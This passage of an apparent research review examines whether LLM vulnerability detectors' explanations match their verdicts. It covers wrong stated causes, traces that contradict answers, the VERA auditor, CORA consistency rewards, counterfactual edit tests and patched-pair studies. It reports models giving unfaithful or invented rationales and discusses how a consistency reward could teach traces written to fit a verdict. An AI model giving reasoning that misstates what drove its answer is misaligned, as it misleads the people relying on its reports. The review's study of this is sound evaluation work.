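Some wrong reasons may result from how the models were tested. Steenhoek and colleagues (2024) reported in *To Err is Machine* that models from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4 Turbo had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on vulnerable and on safe code) of only 0.50 to 0.55. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that results like these underestimate the models because the tests showed them functions without the surrounding code.

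They illustrate the problem with a function that builds up a message in memory. The function stores the message's length in a 16-bit variable, which overflows once the message passes 64 kilobytes. The program then allocates too little memory and writes past the end. GPT-4o correctly called the function vulnerable, but the reason it gave was that the code never checks whether an incoming piece of the message has at least 12 bytes. In the real program, every piece does. This could not be inferred from the model's input, and the researchers concede that such assumptions are almost impossible to supply in practice.

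The CORRECT test framework contains 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. To give as much context as possible, each pair includes the relevant called functions, type declarations and global variables. GPT-4o judges the models' explanations. When a model flags vulnerable code, the answer counts as correct only if the explanation includes the real cause. DeepSeek-R1, the best of 13 models, reached 67% accuracy.

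Two features of the design make that figure look better than it would in real use. First, the prompts mark the statements relevant to the known flaw, which hints at where to look. *From SFT to RL* criticises this kind of setup because a real auditor doesn't know the location in advance. Second, the scoring is generous. An explanation that lists several possible causes passes if one of them is right. In the lenient mode, a false alarm on patched code also counts as correct if it blames something other than the original flaw, whereas in the strict mode the model must look again.

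However, missing context can't fully explain the wrong reasons. Lu and colleagues also supplied callers, called functions and type definitions, and their models still gave many wrong causes.

### Why one study found very few wrong reasons

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) reported a much more favourable result in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*. They tested four general models without security fine-tuning: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. A human rater scored 986 explanations, covering 251 functions, on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the type, location and root cause were all correct. Of these, 928 got a 2, 21 got a 1 and 37 got a 0, so 5.9% fell short of full marks.

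Newer models may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from how the researchers chose and scored the explanations. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have had a perfect detection score. Without patched versions, the test couldn't show whether a model could tell a flaw from its fix. Leaving them out can hide a lot, as with the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, whose explanations also look good on vulnerable functions alone.

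The sample of explanations also seems to favour successful detections. Lira and colleagues say they evaluated explanations for detected vulnerabilities, although they describe sampling from all the functions they analysed. GPT-4.1 Mini missed 24% of vulnerable functions in the same setting, so a random sample of 251 should contain about 61 functions that it called safe. An explanation of why vulnerable code is safe should score 0, but only 17 of the model's explanations did. Either the sample left out most of the misses or the rater was lenient.

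One person did all the scoring, so agreement between raters couldn't be measured, and the choice of judge can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues checked three automatic judges by hand on 400 outputs, GPT-4.1 Mini had wrongly accepted 59, while GPT-OSS-120B had made one mistake. Most of the wrongly accepted outputs gave a plausible type of flaw but a faulty explanation. If a judge wrongly accepted 59 more explanations in the sample with 138 correct alarms, the wrong-reason rate would appear to fall from 89% to about 46%.

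Lira and colleagues also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included these vulnerabilities and their fixes. A model that has memorized a published description can give the right cause without inferring it from the code. This risk applies to all tests on public vulnerabilities, including those of Lu and colleagues, so memorization can explain the gap only if the newer models had memorized more.

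| Study | Model | Verdicts counted | Judge of the reason | Wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | ten general models | correct verdicts, vulnerable and patched code | GPT-5 | 30.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, basic prompt | correct alarms | GPT-5 | at least 87.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | correct alarms | GPT-5 | at most 14% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, apparently untuned | correct alarms | GPT-OSS-120B | about 89% |
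| Lira and colleagues | four general models | vulnerable code, mostly correct alarms | one person | 5.9% |

### A wrong reason can still drive the verdict

All of these figures come from comparing explanations with a reference diagnosis, so they measure correctness, not faithfulness. GPT-4o's explanation about the 12-byte message was wrong, but its verdict may still have depended on that reasoning. Adding a length check to the code and running the model again would test whether it did.

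The 725 wrong reasons that Lu and colleagues counted could be any mixture of faithful and unfaithful ones. Their cosmetic edits don't show which are which, because the edits changed details unrelated to the flaw, not the condition the model had cited. The 1,669 matching reasons are just as uncertain, because the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B often still flagged the code after the flaw was gone, so it may have named real flaws without basing its verdicts on them.

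## How often does the explanation contradict the verdict?

Some explanations support the opposite of the verdict they accompany. For general models, estimates of how often this happens range from almost never to about two-thirds of answers, depending on the definition of a contradiction and on the judge. There is no established rate for fine-tuned detectors.

An explanation can contradict the verdict in two ways. The model might write in its trace that `buf[len]` overflows when `len` is 64, then answer "safe". Anyone who reads only the verdict will miss the flaw that the model described. The model might also report no problem in any of its checks but still answer "vulnerable", which gives the developer a warning without identifying anything to fix.

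The inconsistency rate is the share of answers in which the explanation doesn't support the verdict. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, a study of models that answer questions about images, write it as

$$\text{IR} = \frac{N_{\text{inconsistent}}}{N_{\text{valid}}}$$

where $N_{\text{valid}}$ is the number of answers with a readable trace and a final answer. They also count a trace as inconsistent if it reaches no conclusion, and this choice can matter a lot. Suppose a detector gives 100 answers. Four find a flaw and end "safe", six clear the code and end "vulnerable", and 20 have traces that reach no conclusion. Outright contradictions make up 10% of the answers, but the rate by Cao and colleagues' rule is 30%.

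### Why contradictions are hard to count in free text

The conclusion of a free-text trace is often unclear. A model might write that `buf[len]` would overflow if `len` were 64, that callers probably never pass 64, and that the function is therefore safe. Readers could disagree about whether this is a contradiction or an argument that rests on an unproven claim about the callers. A trace may also list five possible problems without settling any, so either verdict seems to fit.

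In 2023, Ullah and colleagues documented a clear contradiction in the output of a general-purpose Google model. The code it analyzed checked a command for semicolons before using it. The model wrote that the check missed other special characters, such as `|` and `&&`, so an attacker might be able to slip in extra commands. It then answered that the code was safe from this kind of attack.

The SecLLMHolmes benchmark tested eight general chat models on 48 handwritten pieces of code with 17 prompts, for up to 816 answers per model. GPT-4 extracted each yes-or-no answer and summarised the reason in about 100 words. A reason counted as correct if it matched an expert's on at least two of three measures: word overlap, similarity of meaning, and GPT-4's judgement. The answer and the reason were usually both right or both wrong, but every model sometimes gave a correct reason with a wrong answer.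 Some correct answers also came with wrong reasons. With one prompt, a Google model gave 24 correct answers and explained 15 of them, one incorrectly.

Only the first kind of mismatch is necessarily a contradiction, because a wrong reason can still support a right verdict. GPT-4's summaries may also have hidden some contradictions, since a short summary of why the code is safe could easily leave out a remark that the code is unsafe.

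In the data behind Lu and colleagues' 30.3% figure, at most 45 of the 2,166 wrong verdicts, about 2%, came with an explanation that gave the right cause. This rough upper limit doesn't cover contradictions in which the stated cause was also wrong.

### The manual audit behind the "60%" figure

In an audit by Hu and colleagues, two security experts read the free-text traces of four general models on 64 patched pairs with use-after-free flaws.

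| Model | Correct verdicts | Pairs with both versions called vulnerable | Answers citing outside facts | Answers with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 58% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 42% | 44% | 34% |

Outside facts include known vulnerabilities and their fixes. Unverifiable claims are about functions or project conventions not shown to the model. For example, Sonnet 5 classified a Linux kernel function as safe, with the explanation that the kernel always passes the function a valid argument.

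Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts come with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Their table does not support this. The closest figure in it is 61%, the share of Sonnet 5's outside facts that were wrong. The main text gives a range of 55% to 61% for wrong outside facts, but the table has no such rate for the other three models, which cited almost no outside facts.

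Sonnet 5 cited outside facts in 44% of its answers. If each of those answers contained one such fact, about 27% of all its answers included a wrong one. Adding the 34% with unverifiable claims gives 61%, provided no answer had both problems. The same sum is at most 28% for each of the other models. The table covers all verdicts, not just correct ones, and has no count of contradictions between traces and verdicts.

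### How VERA checks an explanation

To make such errors countable, Hu and colleagues built VERA, the Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor. VERA has the detecting model fill in a structured record instead of writing free text. The design treats a memory flaw as a sequence of states. A block of memory can be unallocated, allocated or freed, and a use after free is any access while it is freed. The record has four blocks:

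- **Scope** lists the relevant pointers, their starting states and the operations on them.
- **Trace** lists the paths through the function, the operations on each path in order, and the state after each operation.
- **Property audit** gives a finding for each weakness class.
- **Conclusion** gives the verdict and the rule that the code breaks, if any.

VERA then runs eight checks, one for each type of reasoning failure that Hu and colleagues define. Five are fixed programs, two rely on a language model, and one combines a fixed program with a language model.

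| Check | Failure it looks for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | missing or invented variables and operations, or wrong starting states | program |
| Assumptions | claims about other functions or conventions that the code doesn't support | language model |
| Paths | steps on a path that the record never declared | program |
| Reachability | evidence from code that can never run | program |
| Trace coverage | operations in the scope block that the trace leaves out | program |
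| State transitions | state changes that the operation doesn't cause, or steps in the wrong order | program |
| Aliases | missed or invented links between pointers to the same memory | language model |
| Verdict consistency | conflicts between the trace, the property audit and the verdict | both |

In the earlier cache example, where a model relied on a stale comment, the scope block leaves out the real `free` call, the trace marks the entry as freed too early, and the audit reports a use after free. The scope, assumption and state-transition checks all catch errors in this record. The verdict-consistency check should still pass it under its stated rules, because an access to freed memory supports the verdict "vulnerable".

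The verdict-consistency check has three parts. VERA first checks that the trace contains the steps each reported weakness requires, such as an access after a free. A language model then compares the written rationale with the trace. Finally, a program checks that the verdict is "vulnerable" if the audit reports a weakness and "safe" if it doesn't. Only this last part directly compares the verdict with the stated findings, but Hu and colleagues publish one failure rate for all three parts.

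To test VERA, the researchers planted errors in records that had no serious ones. They used 13 kinds of edit, including adding a variable that doesn't exist, dropping a step from the trace and flipping the verdict. The verdict-consistency check caught every planted contradiction. A judge that used a language model for all eight checks caught 75% to 100% of them, depending on the model and the weakness class. With GPT-4.1 as its language model, VERA's assumption check caught only 20% to 47% of planted errors. With DeepSeek-V3, its alias check wrongly flagged 13% to 25% of the records whose planted error was of another kind.

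The verdict-consistency check raised false alarms on at most 2% of such records, but this is little evidence of how often it does so on ordinary ones. The researchers started from records that VERA had already passed, and they excluded any errors it had found before the edit. Any sound records that the check wrongly rejected would therefore have been left out of the test, even if they made up half of all sound records.

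### What VERA found

Hu and colleagues ran VERA on six general models, using 851 patched pairs from C and C++ projects. The pairs covered five classes of flaw in how programs manage memory and other resources.

| Model | Usable records | Failed the verdict-consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 99.6% | 69% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98.5% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.2% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.8% | 54% |
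| Nemotron 3 Nano | 74.6% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.6% | 50% |

These rates are best read as upper limits on how often the verdict contradicts the explanation, because a record also fails if its trace lacks a step that a reported weakness requires, even when the audit and the verdict agree.

In a separate experiment, the count depended heavily on which model was the judge. Three general models read 3,000 of the records and listed any errors in their own words. One reported 143 cases in which the verdict contradicted the audit (at most 5% of the records), another reported 422 (at most 14%) and the third reported 2,152 (at most 72%).

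The structured format may have caused some failures. In one record, Sonnet 5 set a pointer to null, used it in the next step, and marked the null-pointer weakness as "satisfied". Hu and colleagues treat this as a contradiction because "satisfied" in their scheme means that the code obeys the rule. But the model could have used "satisfied" to mean that the conditions for the weakness were met, in which case it reported the flaw correctly.

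Hu and colleagues also compared VERA with language models that judged free-text traces. A judge with no list of error types flagged almost no verdict contradictions, and one that worked through VERA's eight categories flagged them in at most 5% of traces. The researchers conclude that the simpler judge misses 87% of the flaws VERA detects. However, the 87% isn't a true miss rate, because VERA read the structured records while the other judges read free-text traces that the models had written separately, and an error in one need not appear in the other.

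The finding most relevant to users is that these failures were about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. Of the records with correct verdicts, 64% failed the verdict-consistency check, compared with 59% of those with wrong verdicts. The gap was five percentage points or less for every check compared.

Discarding inconsistent answers would therefore not make the remaining verdicts more reliable. Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time and a team discards every answer that fails the check. Out of 100 answers, the team would keep about 22 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so accuracy would fall slightly, to 57%. The filter might still remove misleading explanations, one of the uses Hu and colleagues propose.

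Failures also tended to affect both versions of a pair. In the results table, both versions failed the verdict-consistency check in 50% of pairs, compared with about 38% expected if failures were independent. Some of the cause must therefore lie in code the two versions share. Hu and colleagues infer that models react to familiar patterns and then invent a trace to justify the verdict. The overlap is consistent with models reacting to familiar patterns, but it doesn't show that they reached a verdict before writing the trace.

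### Rewarding consistency

Some researchers try to remove contradictions by making consistency part of the reward. Cao and colleagues did this with four Qwen models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that read images and text. They first trained the models with GRPO on spatial, mathematical and puzzle questions, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They then used GPT-5 to check about 719,000 answers from different stages of training.

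Inconsistency between traces and answers persisted throughout training and often grew. When the two disagreed, the answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion, which would be odd if the models took their answers from their traces. In an extreme case, none of the smallest model's traces on one puzzle benchmark supported its answers, yet 51.1% of the answers were right. Many of those traces may have reached no conclusion, since the researchers also count such traces as inconsistent.

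Their method, CORA, adds a small classifier that reads the question, trace and answer and estimates the probability that the trace supports the answer. CORA uses this probability, multiplied by a weight, as a second reward. The classifier agreed with GPT-5's labels 87% of the time on held-out examples and 81% of the time on mathematics.

Simply adding the two rewards caused a problem. Late in training, the answers in a GRPO group are often all right, so only their consistency scores differ, and those scores then determine what the model learns. CORA therefore normalises the rewards separately before combining them:

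$$A_i = \alpha\,\frac{r_i^{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_i^{\text{cons}} - \mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward within the group, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the rewards. The simple sum reduced inconsistency on the puzzle benchmark to 0.55%, but its accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 76.6% for CORA.

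The next table shows how CORA changed the answers of one 7-billion-parameter model on that benchmark.

| Trace and answer | Ordinary reward | With CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Trace supports a right answer | 62.55% | 73.55% |
| Trace supports a wrong answer | 20.95% | 22.65% |
| Trace doesn't support a right answer | 12.90% | 2.85% |
| Trace doesn't support a wrong answer | 3.60% | 0.95% |

Unsupported right answers fell by ten points, but accuracy rose only from 75.45% to 76.40%. Training seems mainly to have made the traces support answers the model could already get right. Results on other tests varied. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 17.0% as its inconsistency fell from 15.8% to 8.3%. The smallest model became less accurate and less consistent on those problems.

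One of Cao and colleagues' examples shows how little a trace may need to change to agree with the answer. The question was whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. With ordinary training, the model wrote that the trailer was closer because the cone looked smaller, but then correctly answered "traffic cone". After CORA, the model gave the same answer and still described the cone as smaller, but cited the cone's size and position as signs that it was closer.

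### Why consistency training may not produce faithfulness

The classifier receives only the finished text, so it can't determine whether the trace led to the answer. A detector can get the consistency reward by making its verdict depend on its trace, or by learning to write traces that fit the verdict it would give anyway.

Suppose a detector always answers "vulnerable" for the `store` function, whatever its trace contains. Half of its traces describe an overflow and half describe no flaw, so its inconsistency rate on this function is 50%. In the earlier notation, $p(y \mid x, r)$ is the same for every trace $r$. Training with a consistency reward can raise $p(r \mid x)$ for the traces that describe an overflow until the detector stops producing the others. The inconsistency rate then falls to zero, but $p(y \mid x, r)$ hasn't changed, so the trace still has no effect on the verdict.

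A reward for correct verdicts can also push the model to fit its trace to its verdict. If its verdicts are right more often than its traces, as with Cao and colleagues' models, making the verdict follow the trace would lower accuracy, while rewriting the trace to suit the verdict would not. CORA may still have made some answers depend more on their traces, particularly in mathematics, but the inconsistency rate would also fall if the model only changed its traces to fit its answers.

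### What this means for fine-tuned detectors

None of the inconsistency figures above comes from a model fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities. Hu et al., Lu et al. and Ullah et al. tested general models, and Cao et al. trained their models on questions about images.

Work on fine-tuned detectors tends not to measure how often the explanation contradicts the verdict. Li and colleagues reward a detector's analysis for matching the known flaw, which tests whether the analysis is correct. *VULPO* criticises rewards based only on the verdict. Under such rewards, a reasoning trace that finds the code safe but ends with a correct "vulnerable" verdict would still get full credit.

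The way researchers made the training data probably explains why some fine-tuned detectors rarely contradict themselves. For safe functions, *R2Vul* (2025) tells the teacher model that the function is not vulnerable and asks for evidence to justify that label. The worse examples in its preference training start from the wrong label, so their reasoning should also support the verdict they come with. The student model would then see few contradictions in either set. iAudit gives its finished verdict to the model that writes the explanation. In both systems, a model wrote the reasons to fit a given verdict, so we would expect few contradictions even if the detector based its own verdicts on something else.

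## Does the verdict change when the cited flaw is removed from the code?

If a model labels a function vulnerable and its explanation cites a `memcpy` with no length check, a researcher can add the check, change nothing else and run the model again. If the verdict depended on the missing check, it should change to "safe". No published study seems to have tried this on detectors fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities. A search of preprints since June 2025 turned up none, though a single search could have missed one. Researchers have instead tested fine-tuned detectors on pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions, which show whether the verdict depends on the real flaw, regardless of which flaw the explanation cites.

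### How the test would work

The test has five steps:

1. Extract the cited flaw. A person or another model reduces the explanation to a line and a condition, such as "`memcpy` may copy more than 64 bytes". Explanations too vague to point to a condition need a separate count, because no edit can test them.
2. Edit the code so that the condition no longer holds, and leave everything else alone.
3. Check the edit. The code has to compile, and a reviewer or a set of tests should confirm that the cited condition is gone. They should also record whether the edit removed the real flaw, left it in place or added a new one.
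4. Run the model again with the same prompt and settings.
5. Compare the new verdict and explanation with the old ones.

Almost any edit can change a verdict, so each function also needs a control edit of the same size on a line that the explanation doesn't mention. For the `store` function, the two edits could be:

```c
/* cited edit */
memcpy(buf, src, len < 64 ? len : 64);

/* control edit */
return process(len < 64 ? buf : buf);
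```

Both edits add the same comparison and the same number of C tokens, and neither changes what the program does. If the verdict changes after both, the model is probably reacting to the comparison itself rather than to the protection it gives the `memcpy`.

"Safe" verdicts can go through the same test in reverse. If a model calls a function safe because the code checks the length, deleting that check should change the verdict to "vulnerable".

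The new explanation helps to interpret the result. The table shows what could happen after someone bounds the `memcpy`.

| New verdict | New explanation | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| safe | `memcpy` is now bounded | the old verdict rested on the stated claim |
| safe | no mention of `memcpy` | the edit changed something else that mattered to the model |
| vulnerable | `memcpy` has no length check | the explanation doesn't follow the code |
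| vulnerable | `buf[len]` overflows when `len` is 64 | unclear, because the model has now found the real flaw |
| vulnerable | a different false claim | the verdict probably rests on something that neither explanation mentions |

These readings are tentative, since the new explanation may be as unfaithful as the old one.

### From changed verdicts to an effect

Suppose a detector flags 200 functions as vulnerable, and researchers make both edits to each one. The numbers here are invented.

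| | Control edit changes the verdict | Control edit doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited edit changes the verdict | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Cited edit doesn't | 16 | 124 | 140 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

The effect is the cited flip rate minus the control flip rate:

$$\frac{60}{200} - \frac{36}{200} = 30\% - 18\% = 12 \text{ points}$$

Because every function receives both edits, the uncertainty comes from the functions where the two edits gave different results. The cited edit alone changed $b = 40$ verdicts and the control edit alone changed $c = 16$. With $n = 200$ functions, the standard error is

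$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{56 - 2.88}}{200} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is 12 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 5 to 19 points. The cited flaws therefore seem to affect the verdicts, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many functions.

Without the control, the researchers would have reported a flip rate of 30%, even though an irrelevant edit of the same size produced a rate more than half as high. If every explanation were faithful and no function had a second flaw, removing the cited flaw should have changed nearly all 200 verdicts, but 140 stayed the same. Some of this detector's explanations would be faithful, but for most functions the verdict didn't depend on the cited flaw alone.

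Correct and incorrect explanations need separate totals, because the cited edit fixes the code only when the explanation is correct.

### What could distort the result

A function may have two flaws while the explanation cites only one. If the cited flaw is fixed, the verdict can correctly stay "vulnerable" because the other flaw remains, even if the cited flaw contributed to the original verdict. Researchers can fix each known flaw in turn, and then all of them together, to see whether the model relied on a flaw its explanation left out.

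A related problem arises when the explanation is wrong and the second run finds the real flaw. After someone bounds the `memcpy` in `store`, the model may find the one-byte overflow further down. The verdict then stays the same, even though the first verdict may have depended entirely on the `memcpy`. One way to avoid this is to use false alarms on patched functions. A researcher would correct the length check first, keep the functions that the model still flags citing the `memcpy`, and only then bound the `memcpy`. Patched code can still contain undiscovered flaws, but the known one has been removed.

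Code length is another confound. Most repairs add code, and a detector may have learned that longer functions are more often vulnerable. The added length could then raise its vulnerability score and offset any drop from removing the flaw. A control edit that adds equally long text but leaves the flaw in place corrects for this only if the text affects the score through its length alone.

The edits can also look unnatural. Few programmers would write the control edit above, and a model may respond to its oddness. Testing several versions of each edit would help, including a control that looks like a sensible precaution, such as a null check before the call to `process`. If precautions on uncited lines change as many verdicts as fixing the cited flaw does, the model is probably responding to careful-looking code in general.

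### Similar tests on images and network traffic

The closest published design comes from research on models that answer questions about images. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts Atanasova and colleagues' 2023 method for text. An image editor removes one object from a picture, and eight general-purpose models answer the same question before and after the edit. Another model checks whether their explanations mention the object.

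The study measures how far the answer probabilities move, not just whether the answer changes:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

Here $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the edit. For a detector with two possible verdicts, the shift is the size of the change in the probability of "vulnerable". If that probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict stays the same but the shift is 0.35. This makes the shift useful when few verdicts change. The study's yes-or-no score was often close to its maximum because it counted a failure only when the answer changed and the explanation left out the object.

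This method can detect explanations that leave out a cause, because it checks whether the explanation mentions a given object. The cited-flaw test checks whether the flaw mentioned in the explanation affected the verdict, so it can detect stated reasons that had no influence. A thorough study of detectors would need both tests.

Explanations written after the answer matched the probability shifts better than reasoning traces written before it. Evidently, reasoning written before the answer can still omit what influenced it.

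The researchers put much of their work into checking the edits. In one dataset, only 2,841 of 8,000 candidate images (35.5%) passed the automatic filters. Human annotators later checked 60 image pairs and judged that the editor had removed the right object 93.3% of the time. As a control, the researchers passed images through the editor without removing anything, and the answers changed less than they did after a removal.

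*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes tests for a model that classifies network traffic. After it labels an input, the same model, given a different prompt, lists the tokens that support the label. The classifier then scores the input again with only those tokens, and again without them. The model also suggests one token swap meant to reverse the label, and the classifier scores the changed input. Vulnerability detectors could suggest edits to code in the same way. Deleting the cited tokens would work less well, because the remaining code may not compile or may have a new flaw.

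### How patched pairs differ

In a patched pair, the edit fixes the real flaw, which in `store` is the incorrect length check. If the verdict then changes from "vulnerable" to "safe", it depends on that flaw or on something else the patch changed. This doesn't support an explanation that cited the `memcpy`, because the patch didn't change it.

The two tests overlap when the explanation names the real flaw, because the patch then removes the cited flaw. A rough calculation is possible for the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that Lu, Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline. As described earlier, its scores imply that it named the right cause in 49 of 57 vulnerable functions and flagged 46 of 57 patched ones. If these are matched pairs, then in at least $49 + 46 - 57 = 38$ of them the model named the right cause and still flagged the patched version. Removing the cited flaw therefore changed the verdict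 in at most 11 of the 49 pairs with correct explanations, or 22%. There was no control edit, so the effect of removing the flaw could be smaller still.

The models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned do much better on the same comparison. In 81% to 89% of the pairs where a model named the right cause in the vulnerable version, it was also right about the patched version. However, their scoring seems to count an answer on the patched version as wrong only if the model reports the original flaw again. A model that still called the patched code vulnerable, but for a new reason, might be scored as correct. If that happened often, the two results would be compatible, because the explanations would change with the code while the verdicts did not.

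### Patched code and the "semantic trap"

Huang and colleagues provide the most detailed patched-pair results for fine-tuned language models. They use the term "semantic trap" for a model that learns what vulnerable functions tend to look like but not what makes them vulnerable. They built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions, one with the patched versions as safe examples and the other with unrelated safe functions. They fine-tuned five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, both with labels alone and with reasoning traces.

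The table shows results for models trained with unrelated safe functions and tested on patched pairs. Each figure is the share of functions the model classified as vulnerable.

| Model | Labels only: vulnerable code | Labels only: patched code | With traces: vulnerable code | With traces: patched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 94.4% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.8% | 94.4% | 64.2% | 60.9% |
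| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 96.9% | 95.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 97.4% | 94.8% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Training Llama-3.1-8B with traces cut its false alarm rate on patched code from 94.38% to 64.60%. Huang and colleagues present this as a significant improvement, while noting that the model also missed more vulnerabilities. The share of real vulnerabilities it caught fell by nearly as much, from 96.98% to 69.41%, so the model mainly became less likely to answer "vulnerable" for either version. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the model told the versions apart, grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

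When the researchers trained on patched pairs instead, reasoning traces narrowed that gap for four of the five models. The traces therefore did not reliably make verdicts depend more on the flaw.

These results are weaker than F1, the usual summary score, suggests. The label-only models in the table had F1 scores of about 72% to 73%. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also score about 73%, because the reported figures imply that about 57% of the test functions were vulnerable.

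The false-alarm rates near 94% may partly reflect memorisation. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so each model should catch the same share of them in both tests if the test sets match. But the label-only Llama caught 85.0% in the test with unrelated functions and 97.0% in the patched-pair test. The test sets therefore probably contain different vulnerable functions, and some of those in the patched-pair test may have been in the training data. A model that had memorised a function as vulnerable would be likely to flag its nearly identical patch. Training and testing on patched pairs avoids this problem, and the label-only Llama trained that way flagged 67.6% of patched functions and 77.7% of vulnerable ones. The DeepSeek-LLM figures with traces should also be read with caution, because they almost exactly repeat those for the version trained on patched pairs.

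Qwen3-8B could already write reasoning traces before fine-tuning, so its change in performance shows what the training added. The gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2 to 34.5 points on unrelated functions, but only from 3.4 to 6.4 points on patched pairs. Training on traces helped mostly with unrelated functions, which the model could tell apart without finding the flaw.

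Huang and colleagues also made seven kinds of edit that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming the function, adding comments and inserting code that never runs. These resemble control edits. F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for label-only models, but mostly by no more than about one point for models trained with traces. This suggests that traces made the models less sensitive to surface details. But F1 can stay steady even when many verdicts change, if the changes cancel out, so these scores can't replace a control flip rate.

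The size of the patch also mattered a little. Qwen3-8B trained on labels scored an F1 of 50.4% on pairs whose two versions were almost identical and 63.1% on the least similar pairs in the test. The correlation was weak for every label-only model, with an absolute value of 0.03 to 0.07. It was too small to detect for models trained with traces, but Huang and colleagues warn that those models scored so low throughout that a trend had little room to appear. They also point out that small changes are harder for anyone to judge, even a human expert.

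Another model compared each failed trace with the teacher's reasoning to identify what went wrong. For Qwen2.5-Coder, misread control flow accounted for 32.0% of the false alarms on patched code but only 6.1% of the missed vulnerabilities. Mistakes about how library functions behave accounted for 17.7% and 5.2%, respectively. These errors would suit a cited-flaw test because when a trace contains the false claim that an error path falls through, researchers have a specific path to edit. Nobody yet knows whether the mistake caused the false alarm or only accompanied it.

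### What changed in 15 fine-tuned versions

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, found that models were even worse at telling vulnerable code from patched code. Their CWE-Trace benchmark has 417 vulnerable-patched pairs from the Linux kernel, covering 74 weakness types. Two reviewers checked the samples and kept related functions and type definitions where the flaw depended on them. The pairs from 2025 form a separate set because the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

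The researchers fine-tuned three models on five datasets each, making 15 versions, and also tested eight models without fine-tuning. They didn't ask any of the models for reasoning, so the results concern verdicts alone. Guessing would score 50%. The best overall score was 52.1%, from CodeLlama without fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned version, Qwen3-4B trained on the LineVul dataset, scored 50.4%.

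An average near 50% can come from very different behaviour, as these results on the older pairs show.

| Model | Right on vulnerable code | Right on patched code |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, untuned | 75.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1, untuned | 31.2% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 1.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LineVul | 22.3% | 75.2% |

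If a model always answers but can't tell the vulnerable version from the fixed one, its accuracies on the two versions add up to 100%, however often it says "vulnerable". Every model in the table comes within three points of that sum except the untuned Qwen3-4B, which often gave no verdict, and the scoring counts a missing verdict as an error. Most of Qwen3-4B's apparent improvement after training, from 11.9% overall to 50.4%, came from answering more often.

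Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that fine-tuning shifts the threshold for saying "vulnerable" without teaching the model to recognise flaws. Their data support this well, but their claim that each base model's original bias outweighs the effect of fine-tuning is harder to accept. They measure bias by subtracting accuracy on safe code from accuracy on vulnerable code, averaged over prompts with and without a hint. Llama 3.1 started at −41 points on the older pairs and ended anywhere from −92 to +86, depending on the training data. They also write that fine-tuning often strengthened DeepSeek-R1's tendency to flag everything, but all five fine-tuned versions leaned towards "safe". The untuned DeepSeek-R1 appears to have 7 billion parameters and the fine-tuned one has 32 billion, so the two may not be comparable.

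Telling the model which weakness to look for made little difference. For the best fine-tuned version, the hint raised average accuracy by 1.9 points on the older pairs. If a model's verdicts depended on checking for a particular flaw, one would expect naming the flaw to help more.

In another task, the models received vulnerable code and had to name the weakness type. Training on VDISC, which labels only five types, raised the share of exact answers for those types by 27 to 33 percentage points, though this was measured on only 15 samples from the older set. The same versions still scored below 50% on detection overall, so a model may learn to name a flaw without getting better at deciding whether the flaw is there. If that carries over to written explanations, they could become more accurate while the verdicts stay close to guesswork.

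### When a fix makes the code look more dangerous

Some detectors give a function a higher probability of being vulnerable after it has been fixed. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, studied this in CodeBERT and three similar models, which are much smaller than the language models above. After fine-tuning, these detectors output only that probability, without an explanation.

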